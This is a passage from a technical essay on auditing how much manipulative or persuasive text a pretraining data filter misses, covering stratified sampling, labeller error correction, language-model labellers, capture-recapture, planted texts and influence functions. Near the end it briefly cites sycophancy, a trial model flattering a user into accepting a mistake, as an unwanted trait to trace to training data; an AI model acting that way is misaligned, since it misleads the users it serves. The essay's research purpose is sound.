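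These tests measured a classifier's overall error rate, and the gains could be smaller for a filter's recall. The method works best when the scores show where the errors are, but the misses in the low band are documents the classifier was confidently wrong about. The earlier paper *Online Stratified Sampling* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2010) reported a smaller saving of about 20% of labels, and only for precision. For a first audit, three to six score bands would probably be enough if the lowest gets a generous share of the labels, and bands are easier to explain and check than individual weights.

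### From documents to tokens

The estimate so far is in documents. To convert it to tokens, the auditor counts the tokens of target text in each sampled document and multiplies that count by the number of documents the sampled one represents. The result can depend heavily on a single long text. Suppose that 19 of the 20 missed documents in the first sample are advertisements and letters of 1,000 tokens each, and the other is the 120,000-token novel with one 400-token page about a swindler. Suppose also that the 300,000 target documents the filter caught have 1,000 tokens each.

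| What the auditor counts | Residual | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 95,000 | 76% |
| All tokens in target documents | 660 million | 31% |
| Only tokens in target passages | 92 million | 77% |

If the sample had missed the novel, recall in the second row would have been 77%. The exact interval for the elusion rate doesn't account for this kind of chance variation, because it weights every document equally.

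Sampling tokens instead of documents solves most of the problem. The auditor picks 2,000 random positions in the passed text and labels the passage of a few hundred tokens around each one. A 120,000-token novel is then 120 times as likely to be sampled as a 1,000-token letter, but the auditor reads only a page of it. The share of sampled passages that are target text is an elusion rate for tokens, and the recall formula and intervals work as before, with token counts instead of document counts. YouTube does something similar when it weights videos by views instead of counting each upload once. In the example, about 14 of the 2,000 passages would be target text, so the labels would give nearly as precise an estimate as before.

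An auditor has to decide how to count near-duplicates. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a hotel advertisement, the model trains on every copy, so all 1,000 belong in the residual. A random sample of documents counts them correctly without adjustment. But to estimate how many different texts the filter missed, the auditor has to count each miss as one divided by its number of copies. If ten of the 20 misses were advertisements with 1,000 copies each, they would represent 47,500 documents but only about 48 different texts. It makes sense to report both figures, and to draw the sample after deduplication because the model will train on the deduplicated text.

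Similar pages reduce the precision of the estimate more when the auditor samples whole websites or storage files to save effort. Pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, so each additional page adds less information. With 20 pages from each of 100 sites and a correlation of 0.3 between the labels of pages from the same site, 2,000 labels would give only about as much information as 300 independent ones. Drawing single documents from across the corpus avoids this.

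### Recall for each genre

Estimating recall separately for each genre takes many more labels. The table divides the example into five invented genres. Its last column shows how many passed documents the auditor would have to label in each genre to expect 20 misses.

| Genre | Target documents caught | Target documents missed | Passed documents | Recall | Passed documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
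| Sales copy | 200,000 | 30,000 | 1,500,000 | 87% | 1,000 |
| Political writing and opinion | 70,000 | 30,000 | 2,000,000 | 70% | 1,330 |
| Advice | 20,000 | 15,000 | 1,000,000 | 57% | 1,330 |
| Fiction | 5,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 33% | 1,000 |
| Psychology and everything else | 5,000 | 10,000 | 4,500,000 | 33% | 9,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 95,000 | 9,500,000 | 76% | 13,660 |

A random sample of 2,000 passed documents would contain about two works of fiction that the filter should have caught, far too few to show that it misses two thirds of such works. Separate estimates for all five genres would take nearly seven times as many labels, plus labels for about 100 flagged documents per genre to estimate the filter's precision in each. At three minutes per document, this would take about 700 hours of work, which a large laboratory could easily pay for but many academic groups could not.

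Two thirds of the labels go to the last row, where target text is rarest. An auditor with less money could accept a wider interval there, or use score bands within that genre. Dividing every genre into several bands would be less sensible, because most of the resulting groups would contain no misses. Liu advises having enough positive and negative items in each group, and cites textbook guidance that using more than five to ten groups brings little benefit.

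The auditor also needs to know each document's genre before sampling. A register classifier like the one behind the HPLT figures could supply it. The classifier's mistakes wouldn't bias the overall estimate, since the auditor can treat whatever it labels as fiction as one group. They would make the estimates for individual genres less accurate, because some novels would be counted among the advice columns. Annotators can record the true genre as they label, and the auditor can use it to correct those estimates as long as each document keeps its original weight.

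## How do labelling errors change the estimate?

The estimates so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose a filter misses nothing, but a labeller wrongly marks 1% of harmless documents as target text. In a sample of 2,000 passed documents, the labeller will report about 20 misses, as many as in the worked example. The auditor will estimate recall at 76% when it is 100%. Liu acknowledges this problem for YouTube's figures, but leaves it for a later post and assumes that reviewers are always right.

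### Correcting for known error rates

Two rates describe a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of target documents that the labeller marks as target text. Specificity is the share of other documents that the labeller correctly leaves unmarked. The documents a labeller marks are a mixture of real target text and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

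Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed elusion rate of 1%, a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true rate is 0.5% / 79.5%, or about 0.63%. About half of the 20 misses the labeller found are false alarms, and the labeller overlooked two or three real ones. The filter missed about 60,000 documents, not 95,000. The labeller makes mistakes on flagged documents too, and the same correction raises precision from 60% to 75%. Recall is then 86%, compared with 83% if only the elusion rate is corrected.

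The table shows what the same observed counts (240 of 400 flagged documents and 20 of 2,000 passed ones) would mean with different labellers.

| Labeller | True elusion rate | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1% | 95,000 | 76% |
| Specificity 99.5%, sensitivity 80% | 0.63% | 60,000 | 86% |
| Specificity 99%, sensitivity 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Overlooks half of the target text in passed documents, but makes no other mistakes | 2% | 190,000 | 61% |

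In the last row, the labeller's errors make the filter look better than it is. This happens when a labeller recognises the blatant text that the filter flags but overlooks the subtle manipulation that it passes, which seems quite likely for persuasion. If the labeller instead overlooked half of the target text in both samples, the numerator and denominator of the recall formula would both halve, and the recall estimate would stay the same.

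The correction needs accurate error rates, and specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose the auditor tests the labeller on 1,000 documents known to be harmless and finds five false alarms. The estimated specificity is 99.5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 98.8% to 99.8%. At the lower end, false alarms could account for all 20 finds, and recall would be 100%. At the upper end, recall would be 79%. Sensitivity matters much less here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for dividing test labels between harmless and target documents. In this example, this works out to about 16 harmless documents for every target one.

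It takes less work to have a panel reread only the 20 documents marked as misses and discard the false alarms. But this can only remove misses, so it can only raise the recall estimate. The auditor also has to check for target text the labeller overlooked, for instance by adding known examples to the labeller's pile and counting how many the labeller marks. These should include subtle examples, or the test will overstate the labeller's sensitivity.

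### How far annotators agree

Published corpora rarely give sensitivity or specificity for their annotators, because nobody knows the true labels, so they report agreement instead. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the film dialogues mentioned earlier, three annotators judged whether each of 4,000 dialogues was manipulative. By the published counts, any two of them agreed about 82% of the time. But they called about two thirds of the dialogues manipulative, and people answering at random in those proportions would agree 55% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which here gives (82 − 55) / (100 − 55), or 0.60.

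Annotators agreed less on other dialogue corpora. Kappa was 0.52 for 5,000 dialogues from web videos in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) and 0.43 for the reality-show dialogues of Khanna and colleagues. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that can also handle rating scales. It was 0.61 in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), where annotators chose the more persuasive of two texts and scored the difference, and 0.76 in *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), where two annotators named the techniques in posts that mix languages.

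Annotators agree least about exactly which words contain propaganda. In a trial for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), four annotators marked six articles, and their agreement on the marked passages was only 0.34, measured by gamma. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), which covers persuasion in memes, reports an alpha of 0.83, but that measures one annotator's agreement with the team's final labels, not with another annotator.

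The votes in *MentalManip* also allow a rough estimate of error rates. If every dialogue has a true answer, and annotators err independently and share the same error rates, the numbers of unanimous and split votes imply a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94% for a single annotator. The table shows what would happen if annotators with these error rates labelled 2,000 harmless documents.

| Votes needed to mark a document | Sensitivity | Specificity | False "misses" among 2,000 harmless documents |
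|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator working alone | 88% | 93.7% | 126 |
| Two of three | 96% | 98.8% | 23 |
| All three | 69% | 99.97% | 0 or 1 |

These error rates are probably higher than they would be in an audit. Wang and colleagues chose the dialogues because they might be manipulative, so even the harmless ones were hard to label, whereas most passed documents are things like recipes and match reports. Putting the single annotator's rates into the correction formula with an observed rate of 1% gives a true rate of about −6.5%, which is impossible. Error rates from a benchmark therefore can't replace rates measured on passed documents. The estimated gains from voting are also optimistic, because annotators tend to mislabel the same texts.

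### Mistakes or a vague category?

The correction formula assumes that each document has a correct label. If annotators disagree because they understand manipulation differently, there may be no true rate to estimate.

The web-video dialogues suggest that much of the disagreement is of this kind. Gao and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then calculated what share of the total confidence belonged to those who voted with the majority. If all three were equally confident, a two-to-one vote would score 0.67. The average for all dialogues was 0.87. The 67% with unanimous votes score 1, so the split ones must average about 0.60. This means the lone dissenter was on average more confident than the two who outvoted them. Careless annotators would probably have been less sure of themselves. The definition they worked from left plenty of room for different readings,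 since it covered any language that influences a person's mental state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, which would include most sales talk.

Some disagreement is still error. Khanna and colleagues' annotators found anger and shaming fairly easy to label but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Piskorski and colleagues list deliberate vagueness among the hardest techniques, because the text seems meaningful and the reader has to notice that it isn't clear. An auditor can partly separate errors from unclear definitions by asking annotators who disagree to discuss the document. If one of them says "I missed that", it was an error. If both understand the passage the same way and still disagree, the written definition doesn't settle the case.

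When the definition doesn't settle a case, the auditor should report recall under both a strict and a lenient reading, as with the doubtful texts earlier. Of the 5,000 web-video dialogues, 2,362 were called manipulative by all three annotators, 3,417 by at least two, and about 4,000 by at least one. The next table applies the same three rules to invented votes on the samples from the worked example.

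| A document counts as target text if | Flagged sample (400) | Passed sample (2,000) | Precision | Elusion rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators say so | 200 | 6 | 50% | 0.3% | 90% |
| At least two say so | 240 | 20 | 60% | 1% | 76% |
| At least one says so | 280 | 60 | 70% | 3% | 55% |

Under the lenient rule, precision looks better but recall looks much worse, because disputed documents make up a larger share of the target text the filter passes than of the target text it removes. Some of the 60 documents found under the lenient rule will be one annotator's mistake, so annotators should discuss their disagreements before counting.

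Leaving out disputed documents is a mistake, although benchmarks often do it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's recall was 68% on dialogues with unanimous labels and 63% on the full set with majority labels. A filter audit that dropped its disputed documents would overstate the filter's recall in the same way.

### Language models as labellers

Language models label text cheaply, but their error rates vary widely. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 Chat, released in 2025, on two sets of dialogues with unanimous or otherwise reliable labels. The model detected 94.5% of the manipulative dialogues from web videos but only 45.7% of those from courtrooms. The published precision figures imply a specificity of about 15% on the web-video set and 95% on the courtroom set. An earlier screening had flagged most of the harmless web-video dialogues as suspicious, so the model would surely raise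 fewer false alarms on random text, and newer models may be better. Still, an auditor who tested the model on only one of these sets would have badly misjudged its error rates on the other.

The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. GPT-5 Chat's J was about 0.1 on the web videos and 0.4 on the courtroom dialogues. When J is 0.1, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with its confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

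When target text is rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds even if J is high. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo over a large collection of film dialogue, checked 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged, and judged only 464 of them manipulative.

### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a model to label a large sample, then subtracts the model's average error, measured on a smaller sample that people have also labelled. Suppose a model marks 1.5% of a million documents that passed the filter. Among 2,000 that people also read, the model marks 36 (1.8%) and the people mark 20 (1%). The model overcounts by 0.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 1.5% − 0.8%, or 0.7%.

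A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human figure and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the model's two rates:

estimate = 1% + λ × (1.5% − 1.8%)

When λ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.85%. The auditor chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor model gets a λ near zero and hardly affects the result.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses these formulas to show how many human labels an auditor would need without the model to match the precision of 2,000 human labels combined with the model's. It assumes a true elusion rate of 1% and a model with 80% sensitivity that has labelled a practically unlimited number of documents.

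| Model's specificity | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,100 | 1,700 | 3,100 |
| 99.5% | 1,900 | 2,900 | 3,900 |
| 99.9% | 4,900 | 6,600 | 6,900 |

At 99% specificity, the auditor would do better ignoring the model than using either of the first two methods. The tuned version helps in every row, but even at 99.5% it only about doubles the value of the human labels. So a model can save a lot of reading, but it can't replace the human sample. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested the correction formula against human labels alone on judgements of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None of the seven models they tested was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

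These methods also need the human-labelled documents to resemble the documents under study. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if target text is more common in the human-labelled set than in the documents under study, as it would be if an auditor reused a manipulation benchmark. The correction formula still works, provided the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

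In an example from Fiedler, two judge models graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the uncorrected grades put it 13 points behind with one judge and 12 with the other. Correcting the grades with one set of error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

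A filter audit has the same structure, with flagged and passed documents in place of the two models. A labelling model may well recognise target text better in one group than in the other, so the auditor needs separate human labels for each.

### When the labeller shares the filter's blind spots

The labelling model's error rates are likely to differ most between flagged and passed text when the same model also produced the examples that trained the filter. Suppose the model correctly labels 95% of the target text that the filter flags but only 30% of the target text that the filter passes, with no false alarms. In the worked example, it would count 285,000 caught documents and 28,500 missed ones, which gives an estimated recall of 91% instead of 76%.

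Correcting for the model's overall sensitivity of 79% wouldn't help, because it would scale up both counts by the same factor and leave recall at 91%.

Human labels on a random sample of passed documents reveal the blind spot that the model shares with the filter. If people find 20 misses among 2,000 passed documents and the model recognises six of them, its sensitivity on passed documents is about 30%, with an exact interval of 12% to 54%. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the auditor to know this rate. The shared blind spot makes the model less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the human sample is random and the human labels are right. The annotators shouldn't see the model's answers before labelling, just as they shouldn't see the filter's scores.

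None of these methods can recover target text that the annotators overlook as well.

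## How can an audit find kinds of text the filter regularly misses?

A random sample shows roughly how much target text a filter misses, but it seldom shows what kinds. In the worked example, a sample of 2,000 passed documents contains about 20 misses. If a tenth of all misses were letters in which one relative pressures another for money, a sample of that size would contain two such letters on average, too few for most auditors to notice a pattern. About one sample in seven would contain none.

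Misses tend to form patterns. *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) describes a "missed cluster effect" in active learning, where people label the documents a classifier is least certain about and the classifier learns from those labels. If the relevant documents form several separate groups, the classifier may learn the edge of one group and never select documents from the others for labeling. In a large collection of Reuters news, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed groups after 100 rounds. Persuasion text probably has more such groups than a news topic does.

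### Comparing the filter with a second detector

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging them, letting them go and fishing again. If 30% of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. This method is usually called *capture-recapture*. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists software faults and academic articles among the other things people have used it to count.

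An audit can estimate a filter's recall by running a second detector over the whole corpus, ignoring the filter's decisions. People check a random sample of the text the second detector finds, and the estimated recall is the share of confirmed finds that the filter also flagged. Suppose people check 800 finds and confirm 400, of which the filter flagged 304. Estimated recall is 76%, with an interval of about 72% to 80%. Randomly sampling documents that passed the filter would take about 10,000 labels to give an equally precise estimate.

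The saving grows as the target gets rarer. At a prevalence of 0.0395%, an auditor would have to label about a million random passed documents to find 100 misses, but 800 labels would still be enough in this example if half of the second detector's finds were correct. Bommannavar, Kolcz and Rajaraman (2014), in *Recall estimation for rare topic retrieval from large corpuses*, tested the idea on social media with pairs of detectors ranging from keyword filters to more complex classifiers. Under what they call reasonable conditions, they could estimate recall to within 0.10 absolute error and 15% relative error, often closer, at up to 1,000 times lower cost than unbiased sampling. With an error of 0.10, the estimated recall of the example's filter could be anywhere from 66% to 86%, which is still accurate enough to expose a bad filter.

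The pairs have to be "sufficiently independent", which is hard to achieve for persuasion. The filter must be just as likely to flag a target text that the second detector missed as one that the second detector found.

### When both detectors have the same blind spot

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 explicit texts, such as manuals that name their techniques, and 100,000 implicit ones, such as stories in which a guest flatters his host into lending him money. Suppose also that the two detectors are independent of each other within each kind.

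| Kind of text | Target texts | Filter finds | Second detector finds | Both find | Share of second detector's finds that the filter flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 100,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 54,000 | 90% |
| Implicit | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| All | 200,000 | 100,000 | 65,000 | 54,500 | 84% |

The filter's true recall is 50%, but the estimate is 84%. More than 90% of the texts the second detector finds are explicit, so the estimate mostly measures how well the filter catches explicit text. It also implies that both detectors missed about 8,800 target texts, when the real number is 89,500.

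The estimate can also be too low. If the second detector found 5% of the explicit texts and 60% of the implicit ones, the estimate for the same filter would be 16%. But detectors more often find and miss the same texts. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that lists of people in public health and demography frequently overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated population too small. For a filter, the same kind of overlap makes the estimated recall too high. Almost any detector can easily find blatant sales talk, so recall estimates for persuasion filters will probably be too high as well. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence that the filter is good, while a low one is a fairly reliable sign that it misses a lot.

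The overlap counts can't show whether the estimate is wrong. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption about the cases that no list contains. Two models can fit the observed overlaps identically but give totals that differ by any amount. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't justify an assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

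Adding a third detector helps only partly. A common model for three lists allows any two to be related, but assumes the relation is equally strong whether or not a case is on the third list. If a third detector in the example finds 50% of the explicit texts and 5% of the implicit ones, the model's estimate of the filter's recall is 73%, which is closer to the truth but still 23 points too high.

Splitting the finds by kind gives a better estimate, if the auditor knows the kinds. The last column of the table shows the correct recall for each kind, 90% and 10%. Dividing the filter's correct finds of each kind by these rates gives 100,000 texts of each, and an overall recall of 50%. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops a general version of this method, which requires two lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded characteristics.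 The auditor has to sample the kinds separately, because 400 random confirmed finds would include only about 31 implicit texts, of which the filter would have flagged about three. The implicit texts also differ among themselves, and if some of the stories are easier for both detectors to catch than others, the recall estimate for that row will be too high as well.

### Choosing the second detector

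*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) recommends a second classifier that works on different principles from the first, so that the two don't err for the same reasons. This is sensible, but recent experiments suggest that a different design isn't enough to prevent shared errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models that reason before they answer with Jev, a classifier-like model that only returns probabilities. Both graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from human labels that followed unstated conventions. Even so, two detectors with very different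 designs could easily miss the same persuasive stories.

Using a model from a different company isn't enough either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two leading models' errors was 0.42 when the models came from different companies and 0.40 when both were Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that the more accurate models are, the more their errors coincide.

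The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, partly because the small models were wrong about a third of the time, often on pairs that were easy for the leading models. Such errors do little harm in a second detector, because people confirm what it finds. It can even miss most of the target text, as long as it doesn't miss the same kinds as the filter. A small model that recognises only blatant manipulation would be unsuitable, because it would miss the same kinds.

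The stages of a single filter can't serve as the pair. For example, O'Brien and colleagues gave their classifier only documents that the blocklist had flagged, so the method would estimate the blocklist's recall at 100% no matter how many documents it missed.

For persuasion, the most promising second detector may be one that ignores the wording of the text. It could use library catalogues, which have a subject heading for fiction about swindlers, or readers' accusations that the author of a post is manipulating them. Both signals miss a lot of text, but we have less reason to expect a classifier to miss the same text.

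The only sure way to make the second catch independent is to choose it at random. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for epidemics on university campuses, where students who feel ill are more likely to volunteer for a test. It adds a small random sample of everyone on the campus, called an anchor stream. If flagged documents replace volunteers and the labels are perfect, the paper's estimate of the total number of cases is pF + eU, the denominator of the recall formula. The two-detector method is a lower-effort substitute for the random sample, and its accuracy depends on how independent the second detector is of the first.

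An audit is more dependable for finding patterns in what the filter misses than for estimating overall recall. If the filter flagged 95% of the confirmed examples from shops but only 40% of those from advice columns, the difference deserves attention whatever the overall recall is, and the auditor can read the missed columns.

### Planting known texts

An auditor can also test the filter with texts whose labels are already known. The auditor collects target texts from each genre, checks that the filter's developers didn't train it on them, and runs them through the same pipeline as the corpus, including text extraction and any splitting of long documents. The share of each genre's texts that the filter flags is its recall for that genre. The auditor must remove the test texts from the corpus before the model trains on it.

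Changing the form of a text helps show why the filter misses it. The table gives invented results for 100 planted texts per cell.

| Form of the planted text | Sales copy flagged | Advice flagged | Fiction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete text, as published | 90 | 65 | 50 |
| Paraphrase without stock phrases | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Short passage inside a long, harmless work | 30 | 20 | 5 |

This filter seems to recognise sales copy largely by its stock phrases, because recall halves when paraphrasing removes them. Paraphrasing makes little difference for fiction, but the filter misses nearly all manipulative scenes hidden in a novel. The auditor can then move the same scene to the first page. If the filter now catches it, the classifier is probably processing only the beginning of long documents, and a better classifier wouldn't help. The auditor can also insert a version of the scene with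 the manipulation removed. If the filter flags this version just as often, it is reacting to something else, such as dialogue about money.

Passages inside long works matter because a model can learn from fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short quotations in English documents.

People should write at least some of the paraphrases, because synthetic examples can inflate recall. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase still contains the technique. Otherwise, harmless text that the filter correctly passes will count as a miss.

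A hundred texts per genre are enough to reveal large differences between genres in how often the filter flags them. If it flags 33 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate is about 24% to 43%. The earlier plan, which used random samples, needed between 1,000 and 9,000 labels per genre to expect 20 misses in each.

But this measures the filter's recall on the auditor's collection, which can differ from its recall on the corpus for two reasons. The first is that the collection may have a different mix of genres. In the earlier example with five genres, an auditor who planted equal numbers of documents from each would report an average recall of 56% instead of 76%, because more than half of the target text in that corpus was sales copy, which the filter caught most often. To correct for this, the auditor needs to know each genre's share of the target text in the corpus, and planted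 documents don't provide that information.

The choice of planted texts can also make the estimate wrong. A filter's results on fiction about swindlers are a poor guide to whether it will catch a romance in which a husband slowly cuts his wife off from her friends. Planted texts also can't test the filter on kinds of text that nobody thought to include. Suppose the filter flags 60% of the planted fiction but only 33% of the fiction it should flag in the corpus. If it correctly flagged 5,000 works of fiction in the corpus, we would estimate from the planted texts that it missed about 3,300, when it missed about 10,000.

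### Searching outward from known misses

An auditor can use a few confirmed misses to find others, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match. It is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

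*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used this method to look for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. The researchers compared each question with every document in a sample of the corpus, then had a language model label some of the closest matches. For a set of logic puzzles, they found many exact copies and a few rewordings. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. For another test, no similarity score was above about 0.4, and a manual check found no duplicates.

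The easy puzzles show the main difficulty in using nearest neighbours to find persuasion. A text's nearest neighbours share its subject and general form, but not necessarily the feature the auditor cares about. The neighbours of a letter that pressures a grandmother may be affectionate letters to grandmothers. When Wettig and colleagues grouped web pages automatically, the groups also followed topic much more closely than format. An auditor can reduce the problem by starting from several missed texts that use the same technique on different subjects, and keeping documents that are close to more than one of them.

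An audit can also search for missed text by its wording. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a system that finds exact phrases in web-sized collections, which would find copies of a known telephone script but not a reworded one. A soft search also accepts phrases with similar words, so a search for "only two rooms left" might find "just three cabins remaining". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions that only its soft search flagged as having leaked into training data.

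Velipasaoglu and colleagues automated the choice of search terms. Their program listed words that were more common in the labelled documents than in the rest, and the classifier then selected the next documents to label only from those containing at least one of the listed words. For news about war, such documents were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as documents in general, and the classifier's final recall rose from 54% to about 69%. Across 43 categories, though, the average rise in recall was only 5.1% of its original value, and the rarest categories didn't benefit.

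The easiest approach may be to search by source. If the filter missed one column by an advice writer, an auditor can read 50 others by the same person. The auditor can also list the share of pages the filter flagged on each large website and label a few pages from sites where that share looks suspiciously low, such as a dating-advice site with 1% flagged.

### Asking which texts affect a behaviour

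Influence methods start from a model's behaviour, so unlike the searches above, they don't need text that somebody has already recognised as persuasive. An auditor could take an answer in which a trial model flatters the user into accepting a mistake, and look for the training texts that made that answer more likely. These may include kinds of text that nobody would have thought to list, such as customer service replies.

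Retraining the model without each text in turn would answer the question but is far too expensive, so an influence function estimates the result:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text)

Each g is a gradient, which measures how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on the answer or on the training text. H, the Hessian, measures how the gradients change with the parameters, and researchers have to approximate it. A high score means training on the text probably made the answer more likely.

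Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-scoring texts are the right ones. They trained small models with and without sentences that had a certain property, chose test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked the ten highest-scoring training sentences. Up to 86% of these had the property for one grammatical pattern, but at most 51% did for two others, and 30% did for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. A plain keyword ranking found the reflexives perfectly.

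Many of the remaining sentences were still related to the test case, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". This partly helps an audit, because related texts may be what the definition left out. But these scores came from comparing a correct sentence with an almost identical wrong one, and for reflexives the ranking depended on that comparison. A similar comparison is hard to set up in an audit, because it requires two answers that are identical except for the manipulation.

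Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores based on a single answer favour texts that merely look like that answer. They replace the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When they fine-tuned models on data that was half harmful, removing the top-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait. A simplified version of their method took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, against 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. Scoring the 9.5 million passed documents in the worked example would therefore take about six days instead of 128. This may be the most relevant of the influence methods, because sycophancy is close to what a model does when it exploits a rater. However, the experiments covered fine-tuning, not pretraining, and half of their data was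 harmful, whereas misses are about 1% of passed documents in the worked example.

### Why finding misses doesn't count them

If these searches turn up 500 confirmed misses, the filter missed at least 500 target texts, but the total could be 600 or 600,000. Unlike a miss found in a random sample, one found by searching doesn't represent a known number of documents, because the chance of finding it depends on how closely it resembles the starting examples. For some misses, that chance is practically zero.

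The success rate of a search has the same limit. If 400 of the 1,000 closest matches are target text, the 40% rate applies only to those 1,000 documents, not to the whole corpus. A search that finds no target text doesn't show that the corpus has none, because the auditor may have started from the wrong examples.

### Turning finds into strata

The auditor can use the discovered misses for counting once they are turned into a rule that can be applied to every document in the corpus, such as "any document with a similarity above 0.7 to one of these 30 misses, or from one of these 12 sites". The documents that match the rule form a new stratum, and the auditor draws new, separate random samples from that stratum and from the rest of the corpus.

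In the earlier example with score bands, suppose that 100,000 of the lowest band's 8 million documents match the rule and that these include 15,000 of the band's estimated 20,000 misses.

| Low band | Documents | Labels | Share that is target text | Misses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 8,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 20,000 | 11,500 |
| Matches the rule | 100,000 | 300 | 15% | 15,000 | 2,100 |
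| Everything else | 7,900,000 | 900 | 0.06% | 5,000 | 6,600 |

With the same number of labels, the combined standard error falls from 11,500 to about 6,900. Without the rule, the auditor would need nearly three times as many labels to reach the same standard error. As with poor scores, a poor rule saves fewer labels but doesn't bias the estimate.

Most of the labels should still go to the other 7.9 million documents, because they include any kind of text that the searches never reached. Even if none of the 900 documents labelled there is target text, the 95% upper limit is about 26,000 misses among them.

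The misses that led to the rule don't count towards the new sample, since the auditor didn't draw them at random. They stay in the corpus with the same chance of selection as the other documents the rule covers. The auditor also has to settle the rule before drawing the sample, or it will be tempting to change the rule to fit whatever the sample contains.

Developers will want to retrain the filter on the misses. The new filter needs a test on documents it hasn't learned from, so the retraining set and the audit sample have to stay separate. The audit sample can then be reused. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) drew a weighted sample of labelled images to measure one classifier and reused it for other classifiers and thresholds. The estimates remained good, though slightly worse at high thresholds. An auditor could therefore compare the old and new filters on the same labelled documents, provided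 that each document keeps its original sampling weight.

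## How much can a model learn from the text a filter misses?

Suppose an audit estimates that a persuasion filter has 76% recall, so it misses about a quarter of the text it should remove. A model trained on the filtered data could still have far more than a quarter of the persuasion knowledge it would have had without the filter, because models tend to learn most from the first examples of something new and less from each later one. It could also learn a lot from ordinary text that nobody meant to remove. To measure how much a model learns, researchers have to vary what the filter misses, train models on the filtered data and test them. They have done this with Spanish, medicine and unsafe images, but apparently never with persuasion.

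### Spanish in an English corpus

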